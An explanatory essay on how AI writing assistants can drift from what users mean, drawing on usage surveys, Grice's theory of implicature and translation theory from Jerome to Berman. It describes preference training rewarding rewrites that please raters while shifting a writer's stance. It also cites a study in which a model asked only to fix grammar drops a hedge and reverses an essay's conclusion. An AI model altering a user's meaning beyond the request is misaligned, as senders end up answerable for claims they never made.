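# How writing assistants should stay faithful to what users mean

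## What a writer can mean and what an assistant can change

AI writing assistants complete, draft or revise text that people then send under their own names. Gmail offers one through its "Help me write" button, Microsoft sells one called Copilot with its office software, and many people paste a draft into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask for a better version. Recipients see only the final text and hold the sender responsible for it. If the text says what the sender meant to say, the assistant has been intent-faithful. If its meaning or voice has changed in ways the sender did not ask for, the text has drifted. Both ideas depend on what a writer can mean and how much evidence of that meaning the assistant has.

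### Three ways of helping

With inline completion, the assistant proposes the next few words as a person types, usually in grey after the cursor, and the person accepts them with a keystroke. The assistant works from the words typed so far and perhaps the message the person is answering. It can't tell for certain where the sentence is heading, and the writer may not know yet either. But each proposal is short, and the writer can read it before accepting it.

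Drafting from notes turns a line or two of instruction into a whole message. Someone types "tell the landlord the heating's broken again, be firm" and gets four paragraphs back. The model decides how firm to be, whether to bring up last winter, and whether to threaten to withhold rent. Vendors try to make up for brief instructions with other material. Gmail's tool can adapt to the way a user normally writes and search their stored files and earlier emails for context, according to Gangwar's *Google is working on a simpler, faster way* (2026). Google also appears to be testing a "Describe your message" box that would open by default with every new email, so users would describe the message before writing any of it themselves. In November 2026 the company began extending the tool to many more workplace and school accounts, according to Sood's *Google brings Gemini email summaries and writing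 tools to more Gmail users* (2026). Old emails are good evidence of how a person writes, but much weaker evidence of what the person thinks about something that came up this morning.

When an assistant revises a draft, the writer has already chosen a position, examples and wording. The assistant therefore has far more evidence of what the writer means than when it drafts from scratch, but it can also damage more. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), an analysis of students' exchanges with a chatbot, distinguishes drafting, which produces preliminary content, from revision, which transforms content the student had already developed.

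People mix these modes freely. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people could use a chatbot while writing stories. Of their requests, 38% were for editing, 30% for drafting, 14% for opinions or help with the story, and only 3% for spelling or grammar. Among the students in *NIRVANA* (2026), a dataset of essays written with ChatGPT, some kept little or none of the chatbot's text. Others wrote a draft in their own words, had ChatGPT rewrite it, and pasted the rewrite over their draft before submitting.

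### How many people use them

Fuqua and Townsend's *How Often Does the Public Use AI for Humanities Tasks?* analyses a January 2026 survey of 1,144 American adults. About 44% had used AI at least once to revise their own writing, and 40% to write a paragraph or more. For each task, 15% did so at least weekly. Other pollsters get lower numbers. In March, 28% of adults in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) said they had used AI for "writing something for them", and in early April, 24% of those in YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026) had used it to draft or proofread. Wording probably explains part of the gap, because the January survey offered the answer "less often than once a month", which suits someone who has tried a tool only twice. The growth in use is clearer than its current level. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* puts the share of Americans who never use AI to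 write at 51%, down from 60% in August 2025, and the share who do so at least weekly at 17%, up from 12%.

More than a billion people worldwide use ChatGPT, and writing remains one of its top three uses, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's global figures, in which writing makes up 28.1% of all messages and 39.6% of work-related messages.

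Much of what people ask writing assistants to do is revision. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that writing is the most common use at work. According to a Harvard summary of the study, about two-thirds of those writing messages ask ChatGPT to edit, critique or summarise existing text. At Microsoft, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified 175,274 Copilot prompts from one week in February 2026 for *AI in the Enterprise*, and almost a quarter asked for edits to a text. Over the summer of 2025, the share of prompts to refine existing content rose from under 22% to 28.5%, while the share to generate new content stayed level. In an August 2025 YouGov survey of Americans who write with AI, 48% said they use it to revise particular sentences or phrases and 33% to revise whole documents, while 8% have it write documents that they send unedited.

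### How a model produces the text

Nearly all these tools use a large language model. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The first stage of training uses an enormous body of text to adjust the model so that it gives higher probability to the token that actually came next. The model therefore strongly tends to produce what usually comes next in similar texts.

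This matters for revision, because a chatbot typically does not go through a draft with a pencil, changing a word here and there. It takes the draft as part of its input and generates a complete new text. A "perhaps" in the draft survives only if the model produces it again. (Some tools make targeted replacements instead, which leaves the rest of the draft physically untouched.)

A second stage, preference training, adjusts the model towards outputs that raters prefer. In the classic version, the model produces two or more answers to the same request, and a rater, either a person or another AI model working from guidelines, picks the best one. The developer uses many of these choices to train a separate scoring model, in which a larger gap between two answers' scores means a rater is more likely to choose the higher-scoring one. The developer then adjusts the language model so that its answers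 score higher, usually with a penalty for changing too much from the version that entered this stage. Newer methods skip the scoring model and learn directly from the choices.

This training rewards the model for winning the approval of a rater who compares outputs. The rater can check the answer to a sum or a question of fact, but when the request is to improve a letter, the rater has the draft and the request and usually cannot ask the writer what they meant. A smoother version that slightly changes the writer's position may well win the comparison, and if such versions win often, training pushes the model towards making such changes. Ratings from the actual users would reduce this problem but not remove it, since a user can like how a text sounds without checking it against what they had in mind.

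### What a text carries

In an invented example, a parent writes to a school board, "I'm not totally against phones, but my son stopped talking to his friends at lunch. Maybe try a ban for one term?"

The letter has several layers. The claim is what the parent puts forward as true or proposes to do, here that the boy has stopped talking to his friends and that the school should ban phones for a term. "Maybe" and the question mark keep the strength of the claim low. Claim and strength make up the letter's stance. Some of the content is only implied. The parent never writes that phones caused the silence at lunch, though any reader will take it that way, and "try" suggests that the board would look at the results before deciding anything further. The tone, or attitude towards the reader, is tentative and friendly. The voice is the set of habits by which people who know this parent would recognise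 them, such as "not totally" or the clipped "Maybe try" with no subject. The layers overlap. "Maybe" lowers the strength of the proposal, softens the tone, and may also be a verbal habit.

The standard account of the implied part comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. In "Meaning" (1957), Grice distinguished what a sentence means by the conventions of the language from what a speaker means by it on a particular occasion. A speaker who means something intends to produce a belief or response in the hearer, partly through the hearer's recognition of that intention. In "Logic and Conversation" (1975), Grice explained how hearers work out the intention from the words. They assume that the speaker is cooperating, and so is giving enough information, has grounds for it, and is being relevant and clear. When the words alone would fall short of that, hearers look for a further thought that would make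 sense of them. Grice called this further thought an implicature.

Grice's best-known example is a reference for a student who has applied for a philosophy job. The teacher writes only that the student's English is excellent and attendance regular. The teacher must know more than that and is evidently holding it back, so the reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy. If an assistant is asked to make the reference warmer and adds a line about the student's keen mind, the reference no longer conveys the teacher's message, even though every original sentence is still there.

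Unlike a plain statement, an implicature can also be cancelled without self-contradiction. The parent could add, "though perhaps he's just fallen out with them." If the letter instead states outright that phones have cut the boy off from his friends, the parent can't add this without contradicting it, and has to defend a claim they had only let the board infer.

### What the writer wants from the assistant

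Anyone who uses an assistant is also speaking to it, so Grice's distinction applies to the request too. Requests tend to be brief. The student prompts collected in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) include "make it shorter and more concise" and "make this better using better word other than lust", with no reason given in either. There is also little follow-up in which users could explain what they want. Among the 37,845 Australian conversations that Ma and colleagues studied, those about personal writing or communication averaged 2.57 turns.

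Suppose the parent pastes in the letter and types "make this sound better". The literal request is about how the letter sounds, but the parent presumably wants the board to do something about lunchtime, and perhaps also wants to seem reasonable to people they will meet at the school gate. The parent wouldn't want the assistant to invent facts, add requests or pick a fight with the board, but would never think of typing these limits because a human helper would take them for granted.

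An assistant has the most trouble staying faithful to what the parent has not yet settled. "Maybe" could be politeness from someone who is quite sure a ban would work but doesn't want to seem pushy, in which case an editor helps by firming up the sentence. It could also express real doubt, and then the same edit misreports what the parent thinks. The sentence fits both readings, so an assistant that does not ask has to guess. The parent may also have no worked-out view yet and would have arrived at one by struggling with the wording. In that case the assistant has no finished opinion to be faithful to, and a confident draft may supply one.

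### The letter comes back

The assistant returns this: "I urge the board to ban phones from our school permanently. Phones are destroying our children's friendships: my own son no longer talks to his friends at lunch. Our students deserve better."

| The parent's draft | The assistant's version | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| A ban "for one term" | A permanent ban | Claim |
| "Maybe" and a question mark | "I urge" | Strength |
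| "I'm not totally against phones" | Left out | Claim, and the implied readiness to hear the other side |
| The boy's silence, mentioned next to phones | "Phones are destroying" friendships | Implied content, now a claim |
| One boy | "Our children" | Claim, widened from one case to many |
| "Try", with a review to follow | No trial and no review | Implied content |
| A reason first, then a suggestion | A demand first | Tone and strength |
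| "Not totally", "Maybe try" | "I urge", "deserve better" | Voice |

Almost every one of these changes can be defended on its own. Advice on formal letters often favours putting the request first. A concession gives opponents material, and "maybe" makes a proposal easy to ignore. The new tone may even be what the parent wanted from "sound better", and a parent who dislikes it will probably notice. The change in the proposal matters most and is easier to miss, because it depends on one adverb in a fluent sentence. At the next meeting a board member may ask why this parent wants phones gone permanently, and the parent will have to defend that position or disown a signed letter.

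A model can change a writer's meaning even when asked only to correct grammar. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had three commercial models revise student essays on self-driving cars, written before ChatGPT. One student had concluded that, since the perks did not outweigh the cons, "perhaps America is not ready" for such cars. The sentence had no grammatical errors, but a Claude Haiku model told to correct only grammar dropped the "perhaps" and added that the country would be unready only until it could introduce the cars efficiently. It also reversed the comparison, so that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The model's input included an expert's comments as well as the essay, and these may have led it to change the content. Abdulhai and colleagues chose the passage as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often grammar checks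 change the meaning this much.

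## What translators have meant by fidelity

A translator, like an assistant that rewrites a draft, produces a new text that readers take as somebody else's. Almost none of the original words can be kept in another language, so the translator has to decide what must stay the same. The relation a translation should have to its original is usually called fidelity. Translators have judged it by the words, the sense, the effect on readers and the purpose of the translation, and one of these standards may require a change that another forbids.

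### Word for word or sense for sense

In 46 BC the Roman orator Cicero wrote a preface to his Latin translations of two Greek speeches, one by Aeschines and one by Demosthenes. The preface survives, but the translations are lost. Cicero says in it that he translated as an orator would, keeping the ideas and the general style but changing metaphors and wording to suit Latin. He compared words to coins and thought he owed his readers the same total value, but not the same number of words.

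Jerome, the church scholar behind the standard Latin Bible, quoted this preface in his own defence in 395. He recounts in *Letter 57* that a monk named Eusebius, who knew no Greek, had asked him to translate a letter from Bishop Epiphanius to Bishop John of Jerusalem and to simplify the argument. Jerome dictated a version quickly and asked Eusebius to keep it private. Eighteen months later someone stole it from Eusebius's desk, and critics accused Jerome of falsifying the original. Among other things, he had translated "honourable sir" as "dear friend" and left out a respectful title.

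The critics also objected to the opening line, which Jerome had translated as "we ought not to misuse our position as ministers to gratify our pride". They wanted "we ought not to be carried away by the estimation of the clergy", which follows the Greek closely but is hard to make sense of. The disputed Greek noun, *oiesis*, can mean an opinion or a high opinion of oneself, so "pride" is a fair reading. Jerome added the misuse of a position himself, to explain what such pride leads to.

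Jerome wrote in a letter that his rule was to translate "sense for sense and not word for word", because a literal version sounds uncouth and hides the meaning. He made an exception for scripture, where he thought even the order of the words was a mystery. But later in the letter he shows the evangelists quoting the prophets very loosely, and concludes that in scripture too the sense is what matters.

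The rule's weakness is that the translator decides what the sense is. Jerome suspected that his rival Rufinus was behind the attack. Some years later, Rufinus published a translation of the theologian Origen that Jerome thought misleading, and cited Jerome's letter in support of his method. Jerome told his own critics that anyone could compare his Latin with the Greek, but that only helps people who read both languages, and Eusebius had needed a translation because he couldn't read Greek.

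### Dryden's three ways

In a 1680 preface collected in *On Translation*, the English poet John Dryden distinguished three ways of translating. Metaphrase is translating word by word and line by line. In paraphrase, the translator keeps the author in view but follows the sense more strictly than the words, and may amplify the sense but not alter it. In imitation, the translator takes some general hints from the original and departs from both words and sense at will.

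Dryden compared metaphrase, or word-for-word translation, to dancing on a rope with chained legs, where the dancer can at best hope not to fall. Even a free translator loses things when space is tight. Dryden noticed that Horace left out Ulysses' sufferings when he compressed the first three lines of the *Odyssey* into two of Latin. Imitation may produce a better poem, but it doesn't give readers who want to know what Virgil thought what they are owed. Dryden held that a translator has no more right to improve the original than a portrait painter has to correct the sitter's nose. Ovid is wordy, but if the translator prunes him, "he is no longer Ovid".

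The poet John Denham defended freer methods by arguing that the spirit of a poem evaporates when someone pours it into another language, so the translator has to add new spirit. Dryden replied that this objection applies only to literal translation, because a translator who is free to change the expression can preserve the whole thought.

Dryden's own practice shows how hard it is to keep to that line. In 1680 he defined imitation as writing what the author would have written in the translator's own age and country. In 1685 he admitted to adding and omitting a good deal, and hoped that his additions were either already hidden in the poet or what the poet would have written if he were a living Englishman. By 1697 he was trying to make Virgil speak "such English as he would himself have spoken" in Dryden's England, which is almost how he had defined imitation.

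Dryden also saw that a translator can get every thought right and still lose what makes the author distinctive. He wrote that Virgil and Ovid are both sweet, but as different as sugar and honey. English poets had aimed so steadily at smooth verse that he couldn't have told their translations of the two poets apart.

### Moving the reader or the author

The German theologian Friedrich Schleiermacher thought Dryden's aim for Virgil made no sense. *Schleiermacher and the Problem of Blendlinge* (Pym, 1995) describes his lecture *On the Different Methods of Translating*, given to the Royal Academy of Science in Berlin in 1813, as a standard reference for later theories. In it, Schleiermacher allowed the translator two paths. One leaves the writer alone as far as possible and moves the reader towards the writer, by bending the translator's language so that the work still feels foreign. The other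 moves the writer towards the reader, so that the Roman historian Tacitus writes as though he were German. Schleiermacher held that a translator must choose one path and stick to it, because a mixture would leave writer and reader in different places.

In a Russian novel, a clerk might address a colleague as "Ivan Petrovich", using his first name and patronymic. A translator who moves the reader toward the author keeps this form and lets the reader learn over several chapters that it is respectful without being distant. A translator who moves the author toward the reader has to choose between "Ivan", which is too familiar, and "Mr Sokolov", which is too stiff.

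Schleiermacher preferred to move the reader toward the author because he thought people form their thoughts in and through a particular language. To work out what Tacitus would have written as a German, a translator would have to remove everything Latin had contributed to Tacitus's mind since childhood and add everything German would have contributed. Schleiermacher called this goal unattainable, and also empty because nothing of the author would be left to be faithful to.

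The obvious complaint about this method is that it produces ugly prose. Schleiermacher agreed that it was a humiliation for a good writer, and compared such translators to parents who hand their children over to acrobats. He thought the method worthwhile where the public already wants foreign works and the language is flexible enough. A harder objection is that Tacitus did not sound foreign to Romans. But the method is meant to give readers the experience of a cultivated German who reads Latin well and always feels that it is not his own language, rather than the experience of a Roman.

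Schleiermacher also remarked that people translate within their own language whenever they feel that another person's words would carry more or less weight if they said them themselves. That is closer to what an assistant does with an English draft, but he left it to feeling and gave no rules.

### The same effect on a different reader

The American linguist Eugene Nida worked on Bible translation, where readers might never have seen snow. His *Principles of Correspondence* (1964) distinguishes two kinds of equivalence. Formal equivalence matches the message in form and content, sentence for sentence and concept for concept. Dynamic equivalence aims to give the new readers substantially the same relationship to the message as the first readers had, in completely natural language. Under dynamic equivalence, "white as snow" can become "white as egret feathers" if that is what the new readers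 say of very white things.

Nida's best-known example is Paul's instruction to the Romans to greet one another "with a holy kiss". A formal translation keeps the kiss and explains in a footnote that people greeted each other this way in New Testament times. As an example of dynamic equivalence, Nida cites J. B. Phillips's version, which replaces the kiss with "a hearty handshake all around".

The translation scholar Lawrence Venuti attacked Phillips's translation of "holy kiss" as a handshake in a lecture and concluded that the principle behind it was invalid. Translationista's *Farewell, Dynamic Equivalencer* (2011) agreed that the handshake moves the Bible to something like 1960s Connecticut, but replied that one bad example doesn't refute a principle. Other translators' solutions support that reply. The phrase becomes "greet warmly" in Pökoot because a public kiss between men would be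 completely unacceptable, according to tips.translation.bible's *with a holy kiss*. A literal kiss would shock those readers, as it never shocked Paul's. A version in Cheke Holo keeps "holy", which Phillips lost. So the handshake also fails Nida's own test, because it turns an act of worship into a polite greeting.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe how Christians in first-century Rome responded to the letter. The translator has to reconstruct the effect from the text and its history, then guess how modern readers will respond. A defender of Nida can say that formal translators also have to interpret, and that Nida at least asks translators to consider whether anyone will understand the result. Nida also accepted that the right degree of closeness depends on the kind of message, the audience, and the purposes of author and translator. For example, an ethnographer translating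 a storyteller's jokes may want to show how a people thinks, even though the storyteller only wanted a laugh.

### The purpose decides

The German scholar Hans Vermeer's main rule was that the purpose of a translation determines the method. He called this purpose the *skopos*, Greek for "aim". For example, a French recipe that sets the oven to "thermostat 6" should read "180°C" in a British cookbook, but the translator should keep "thermostat 6" in a study of French kitchens.

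Vermeer argues in *The Translation Studies Reader* (2012) that a source text is written for one situation and its translation has to work in another, so someone has to decide the translation's goal. The client and translator should negotiate the goal and the conditions, and the commission, his term for the instruction to translate, should state both. Close imitation is a legitimate goal and a common one in literature, but Vermeer rejects the idea that a text has only one correct translation.

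Critics objected that some texts, above all works of art, have no purpose. Vermeer answered that writing is an action, and that every action by definition has an aim someone could state. Even art for art's sake has the aim of making that kind of art. This answer protects the theory, but if every translation has a purpose, the rule excludes nothing. Vermeer concedes that the theory does not state which principle to follow in a given case. Chesterman, in *Skopos theory*, asks whether the theory describes what translators do or prescribes what they should do.

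A more damaging charge is that the theory lets the client overrule the author. Pneuma Review's *The End of an Era?* gives the example of a translator who changes "Sorbonne" to "Oxford" on a CV for British employers. The new name quickly conveys the university's standing, but it is false. Vermeer would reply that a translator is an expert who does more than take orders. *Starting to Unask What Translatology Is About* ties the translator's freedom to responsibility for the result, which gives a conscientious translator grounds to refuse such a change. But the client and the translator settle the purpose without the author, who may be dead.

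### Nord's amendment

In *Function plus Loyalty*, Christiane Nord (2007), a translator and theorist of Vermeer's school, quotes the translation scholar Anthony Pym's phrase "mercenary experts" and concedes that the purpose rule alone could mean that the end justifies the means. She therefore limits the purposes a translator may accept. Translators owe loyalty to the author, the client and the readers, none of whom expects betrayal. Above all, they must not turn the author's communicative intentions into their opposite. When they depart from what readers expect of a translation, they should say what they have done and why, because readers who don't know the original would otherwise be deceived.

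Nord separates loyalty from fidelity, by which she means a likeness between two texts. Her example is the Greek word *porneia*, which in different New Testament passages can mean prostitution, incest, adultery or marriage to a gentile. A translator who writes "fornication" every time is faithful to the surface of the text. But modern readers of some passages will then either find Paul quaint or think of something they would never do, and feel that his appeal to change how they live does not concern them. In their German New Testament of 1999, Nord and her husband, the biblical scholar Klaus Berger, used phrases such as "sex scandal" and "sexual greed", and explained their method in a long preface. One reviewer found the modernising "completely idiotic". Nord replied that critics should judge a translation by its declared purpose.

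The weakness of this approach is that translators may not know what the author intended. John 1:5 can be read as saying that the darkness did not understand the light or that it could not overcome it. Nord and Berger chose a version of the second reading. One of their two reasons was that a writer who hopes to win people over would not begin by telling them that the effort is useless. That is plausible, but it resolves an ambiguity in the text by guessing what the author intended. Nord answers that lay readers cannot choose between the readings themselves, and that the translator must disclose and justify the choice, for instance in a footnote, though a footnote helps only the readers who look at it.

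### One saying, four translations

Suppose a housing officer has ordered a translation of what a Spanish-speaking tenant tells him, to find out how many people live in her flat. She describes the evening her brother-in-law moved in with two dogs: "*Éramos pocos y parió la abuela.*" Literally, this means "There were few of us, and Grandma gave birth." Spaniards say it when something makes a crowded or difficult situation worse, and the "few" is ironic.

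| Standard | English version |
|---|---|
| Schleiermacher: move the reader to the author | "There weren't many of us, and then Grandma gave birth." |
| Nida: dynamic equivalence | "Just what we needed!" |
| Vermeer: the officer's purpose decides | "The flat was already overcrowded when he arrived." |
| Nord: the same purpose, with loyalty to the speaker | "She joked that he was the last thing they needed. (The saying suggests a full home; she gave no number.)" |

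The version with Grandma keeps the joke's image, but a hurried officer may record a new baby in the household. "Just what we needed!" conveys the exasperation but doesn't mention crowding, which is all the officer wants to know about. The third version answers the officer, but it tells the housing office outright what the tenant only implied with a joke, and she could lose her home over it. The last version protects her, but no actor could get a laugh with it. No compromise would satisfy all four standards, because Schleiermacher's requires keeping the grandmother in the sentence and Nida's requires taking her out.

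A different purpose would change only some of these versions. If a theatre had commissioned the translation for a comedy, a translator following the purpose rule would write a funny line, and this would be consistent with loyalty.

### Norms and promises

The Israeli scholar Gideon Toury asked which standards translators actually follow. In *The Nature and Role of Norms in Translation* (1995), he defines norms as a community's shared ideas of right and wrong, turned into instructions for particular situations, with penalties for breaking them. The translator's basic choice, which Toury calls the initial norm, is whether to follow the norms of the original text and its culture or those of the receiving culture. Following the first set gives a translation what he calls adequacy, while following the second gives it acceptability but almost inevitably shifts it away from the original.

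In practice, translators' decisions combine the two. Toury mentions Shlomo Izre'el, who translated an Akkadian myth into Hebrew for performance to Israeli audiences. Izre'el used many biblical words to give the text an ancient flavour, but set them in modern Israeli grammar so that listeners could follow. Toury argues that even what counts as equivalence depends on the norms of a time and place.

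Toury was trying to explain translators' behaviour. His account of what a community accepts cannot show that the community is right to accept it, but it does explain why a breach of the usual practice annoys people even when they can't say what the rule was. Readers who are used to solemn Bibles, for example, will find "sex scandal" wrong however the translator justifies it in the preface. The other theories leave this reaction out.

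Andrew Chesterman, a translation scholar in Helsinki, reintroduced the idea that translators have obligations. *From memes to norms* (Chesterman, 2016), a chapter of a book first published in 1997, separates expectancy norms, which are what readers expect a translation to be like, from professional norms, which govern the translator's work. Under the three professional norms, translators should be accountable to the people involved, help them communicate as well as possible, and keep a relevant similarity between the two texts. What makes a similarity relevant depends on the text and the task, so the last norm allows a close translation of a contract and a loose one of an advertisement.

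In 2001 Chesterman proposed a Hieronymic Oath for translators, named after Jerome (Hieronymus in Latin). Translators would swear not to represent their source texts in unfair ways, to make translations as accessible as the task allows, to follow clients' instructions, and to tell clients about problems they could not solve. These promises can conflict, most obviously when a client's instructions would misrepresent the source, and "unfair" leaves much to judgement. The oath provides for arbitration in disputes. Its wording is also practical because it lets translators depart a long way from the original's phrasing, provided they still represent the original fairly.

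### Accuracy under oath

Court interpreters have much less freedom. Under the code of ethics of the National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators, an American professional body, they should preserve every element of the message, without additions, omissions, explanations or paraphrase. They should carry over hedges, false starts and repetitions, and keep the speaker's register, style and tone. If they did not hear or understand something, they should ask rather than guess. The interpretation should still sound natural in English, so they do not have to translate word for word.

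It forbids much that the theorists allow. Jerome's simplified argument would break it, as would a translator's note on what a saying means. So would dropping a "perhaps", as the grammar-checking model did with the student's essay. Courts are strict because jurors judge a witness partly by manner, and they may believe a hesitant answer more than they should if the interpreter makes it sound smooth. Most jurors cannot check the English against the original, and usually only the English goes into the written record. A court can also be strict because the witness is present. If "Grandma's baby" baffles the jury, a lawyer can ask the witness what she meant.

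Critics of such codes point out that completeness and tone can conflict. English has no polite form of "you" to match the Spanish *usted*. An interpreter who adds "sir" to convey that politeness has added a word the witness never spoke, but leaving it out makes the witness sound less polite. Supporters can answer that the code protects tone as well as content, which gives the interpreter a reason to look for an equivalent, though it doesn't settle how closely "sir" matches the politeness of *usted*.

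The linguist Susan Berk-Seligson showed that such choices matter to listeners. She had taped interpreters in American courts and found that they sometimes added polite forms to testimony and sometimes left them out. In an experiment described in *The Bilingual Courtroom* (1990), mock jurors heard recordings of a witness testifying in Spanish through an interpreter. In one version the interpreter kept the witness's polite forms of address, such as "sir", and in the other left them out. The facts in the testimony were the same, but people who heard the polite version rated the witness as more convincing, competent, intelligent and trustworthy.

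The listeners rated a recording without having to weigh other evidence or agree on a verdict, so the experiment does not measure how often a missing "sir" changes the outcome of a trial. It does show that an interpreter can damage a witness's standing without getting any facts wrong. Jerome had counted the missing "honourable sir" among the trifles in the case against him. But Epiphanius was writing to criticize another bishop's opinions and call him to repentance, and in a letter like that the form of address is part of the message.

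## How translations drift from their originals

Interpreters rarely mention that they have dropped a "sir", and translators of novels rarely mention that they have joined two sentences or settled for a plainer word. Each change usually has a sensible reason, but comparing a whole translation with its original shows that many of these changes together have made the book more conventional than the one the author wrote.

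### Berman's twelve tendencies

Berman (1985), a French translator of German and Latin American literature, described twelve "deforming tendencies" in translations of foreign prose. He thought every translator gives in to them to some extent, mostly without noticing, because translators adapt foreign works to fit their own language and culture.

Clarification makes definite what the author left indefinite. Jerome clarified Epiphanius's letter when he explained what clerical pride leads to. Clarifying takes extra words, so it contributes to expansion. Berman thought these words usually added bulk but no meaning, and complained that Armel Guerne's French translation had made the already vast *Moby-Dick* bloated.

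Ennoblement makes a translation more elegant than its original. In Milan Kundera's Czech novel *The Joke* (1967), the sky is blue, but in the first French version, October hoists its sumptuous flags under a periwinkle sky. Berman counted popularization, in which the translator turns plain speech into made-up slang, as the same fault in reverse.

Translators also lose repetitions, which Berman discussed as the destruction of a text's underlying networks of meaning. In one book, the Argentine novelist Roberto Arlt scattered words for an outsize gate, an outsize cage and a giant, all with the Spanish ending *-ón*, which indicates large size. A translator who meets these words pages apart and finds a good equivalent for each will lose the connection between them, and nobody who checks the translation sentence by sentence will find a mistake.

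Berman's other eight tendencies are these:

| Tendency | What the translator does | For example |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | Tidies the sentence structure and turns verbs into abstract nouns | Dostoevsky's tangled sentences come out orderly |
| Qualitative impoverishment | Replaces an expressive word with a flat one | Peruvian *chuchumeca* becomes "whore" |
| Quantitative impoverishment | Uses one word where the author used several | Spanish *semblante*, *rostro* and *cara* all become "face" |
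| Destruction of rhythms | Changes the punctuation, and with it the pace | A Faulkner passage with four punctuation marks has 22 in French |
| Destruction of linguistic patterns | Mixes in constructions the author avoided | A writer who never explains acquires a few "becauses" |
| Destruction or exoticization of dialect | Standardizes it, or swaps it for a local one | Buenos Aires slang becomes Parisian slang |
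| Destruction of idioms | Substitutes a home-grown equivalent | Conrad's "Bedlam" becomes Charenton, an asylum near Paris |
| Effacement of layered languages | Merges two languages into one | The French conversations in Thomas Mann's German *The Magic Mountain* stop standing out in a French version |

Berman supported the list with well-chosen passages but no counts. Some of the tendencies he lists also oppose each other, so a hostile critic could accuse almost any translation of at least one. Finding out whether translators really lean one way requires studying large numbers of texts, which linguists began to do in the 1980s.

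### Counting small words

Explicitation means spelling out in a translation what the original left implicit. Much of it comes from differences between languages or in what readers know. Spanish has two verbs for "to be", so anyone translating from English has to choose between them, which tells readers a little more. English readers may not know that the Alster is a lake in Hamburg, so the translator writes "Lake Alster". In 1986 the linguist Shoshana Blum-Kulka proposed that translators also add explicitness that these differences don't explain. Under her explicitation hypothesis, they connect sentences more explicitly than the original writers did, whatever the two languages. "He missed the train. He lost the job" might become "He missed the train, and so he lost the job." Blum-Kulka suggested that the translator's work of interpretation might produce this effect but did not explain how.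 Perhaps translators tend to write down a connection they have had to work out.

Mona Baker, who pioneered the use of large text collections to study translations, proposed in the 1990s that four features might appear in translations between any two languages. Scholars came to call them universals, though they were hypotheses. One was explicitation, in which translators state what the original only implies. In simplification, they shorten sentences, resolve ambiguities and use a narrower vocabulary. In normalization, they follow the typical patterns of the receiving language and may exaggerate them, for instance by finishing a sentence that the author broke off. Levelling out means that translated texts resemble one another more than texts originally written in the same language do.

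In *On Toury’s laws of how translators translate* (2008), Pym objected that these four overlap and sometimes conflict. Spelling things out makes sentences longer, while simplification makes them shorter, so sentence length is poor evidence for either.

The best-known test looked at the optional "that" in English sentences such as "She said that she would come". Maeve Olohan and Baker (2000) compared how often "that" followed the verbs "say" and "tell" in a collection of published translations into English and in a similar collection of original English writing. The translators included it more often with both verbs. Since nobody teaches translators to do this, Olohan and Baker suggested that they were unconsciously making their texts more explicit.

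Pym's simpler explanation was that translators may just have carried "that" over from the original, since speakers of nearly all the languages he asked about cannot leave out its equivalent. Olohan and Baker's method could not show whether he was right, because their collections contained only English. The same collections also provide little evidence that translators use a narrower range of words. By the time of *Leave it out!*, Olohan's follow-up study, each collection held over six million words. The translations contained 75,780 different word forms, compared with 74,346 in the originals, even though the set of originals was slightly larger. Foreign names may account for some of the difference.

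Dorothy Kenny avoided the problem of the missing originals in *Lexis and Creativity in Translation* (2001) by pairing German literary works with their English translations. She used a computer to find words that occurred only once, and from these she picked out the writers' own coinages. She also looked at unusual word combinations, then checked what the translators had done with each. They had replaced many of the inventions with conventional English but kept others strange, and some translators had invented words of their own. Kenny found that normalization was frequent but far from universal.

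### Caution, or just grammar

Toury proposed two laws of how translators behave. Under the law of growing standardization, they tend to replace expressions peculiar to a text with stock expressions from the receiving language. For example, Pym likes to put Australian expressions into his academic articles, and translators either drop them or replace them with standard ones. Under the law of interference, features of the original tend to carry over into the translation. These include inconspicuous features such as paragraph breaks, which few translators change without a good reason.

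The laws seem to contradict each other, since the first makes translations resemble other translations and the second makes them resemble their originals. Toury answered that social conditions determine which is stronger. Translators standardize more when translation has a marginal place in the receiving culture, and readers tolerate more interference when the original comes from a prestigious culture.

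Pym traced both laws to a single motive, avoiding risk. A translator who tries a strange phrase gets little reward if it works and is blamed if it doesn't. When a translator has three more or less correct versions of a phrase and no time to look anything up, one safe choice is whatever sounds most normal, or a vaguer word that is unlikely to be wrong. The other is to stay close to the source, which someone else will have to answer for. Many translators work with a translation memory, a program that offers wording from earlier jobs, often supplied by the client. In a small experiment that Pym cites, translators accepted the memory's suggestions even when these were clearly wrong. Medieval translators of Arabic science were similarly cautious when they stuck to the words of texts they only half understood.

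This account is attractive, but if caution can lead to both conventional and foreign-sounding wording, almost any result will fit it unless we know beforehand where the translator saw the danger. Pym offered the argument with a story about a translator at work rather than a measurement, and did not claim it was a law. *Risk Management in Translation* (Pym, 2025) extends the approach to machine translation and generative AI.

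Other linguists doubt that explicitation needs a special explanation. Viktor Becher argued in "Abandoning the Notion of 'Translation-Inherent' Explicitation" (2010) that researchers had accepted Blum-Kulka's hypothesis without ruling out ordinary differences between languages. For example, a good German version of the English sentence "Theorists have tried two schemes" means, word for word, "So far, two hypotheses have been worked with." The translator has added "so far", which looks like explicitation, but has also dropped the theorists, because German *Theoretiker* sounds odd there. Dropping them leaves an empty slot at the front of the German sentence, which "so far" fills. Anyone who counted only the additions would mistake the translator's effort to write decent German for a universal tendency to explain things.

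Juliane House went further in "Beyond Intervention: Universals in Translation?" (2008), arguing that there are no universals of translation beyond those of language itself, because what translators do varies with the language pair, the direction, the genre and the period. A translator may add connections when translating from English into German but have no reason to add them in the other direction.

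The Hungarian scholar Kinga Klaudy proposed a test that Becher thought more promising. If differences in grammar and style between two languages explained everything translators add, translators working in the opposite direction would leave out the same things. Klaudy predicted that they often would not, because they prefer the more explicit form when they have a choice. Pym's account suggests the same, since a superfluous explanation rarely gets a translator into trouble.

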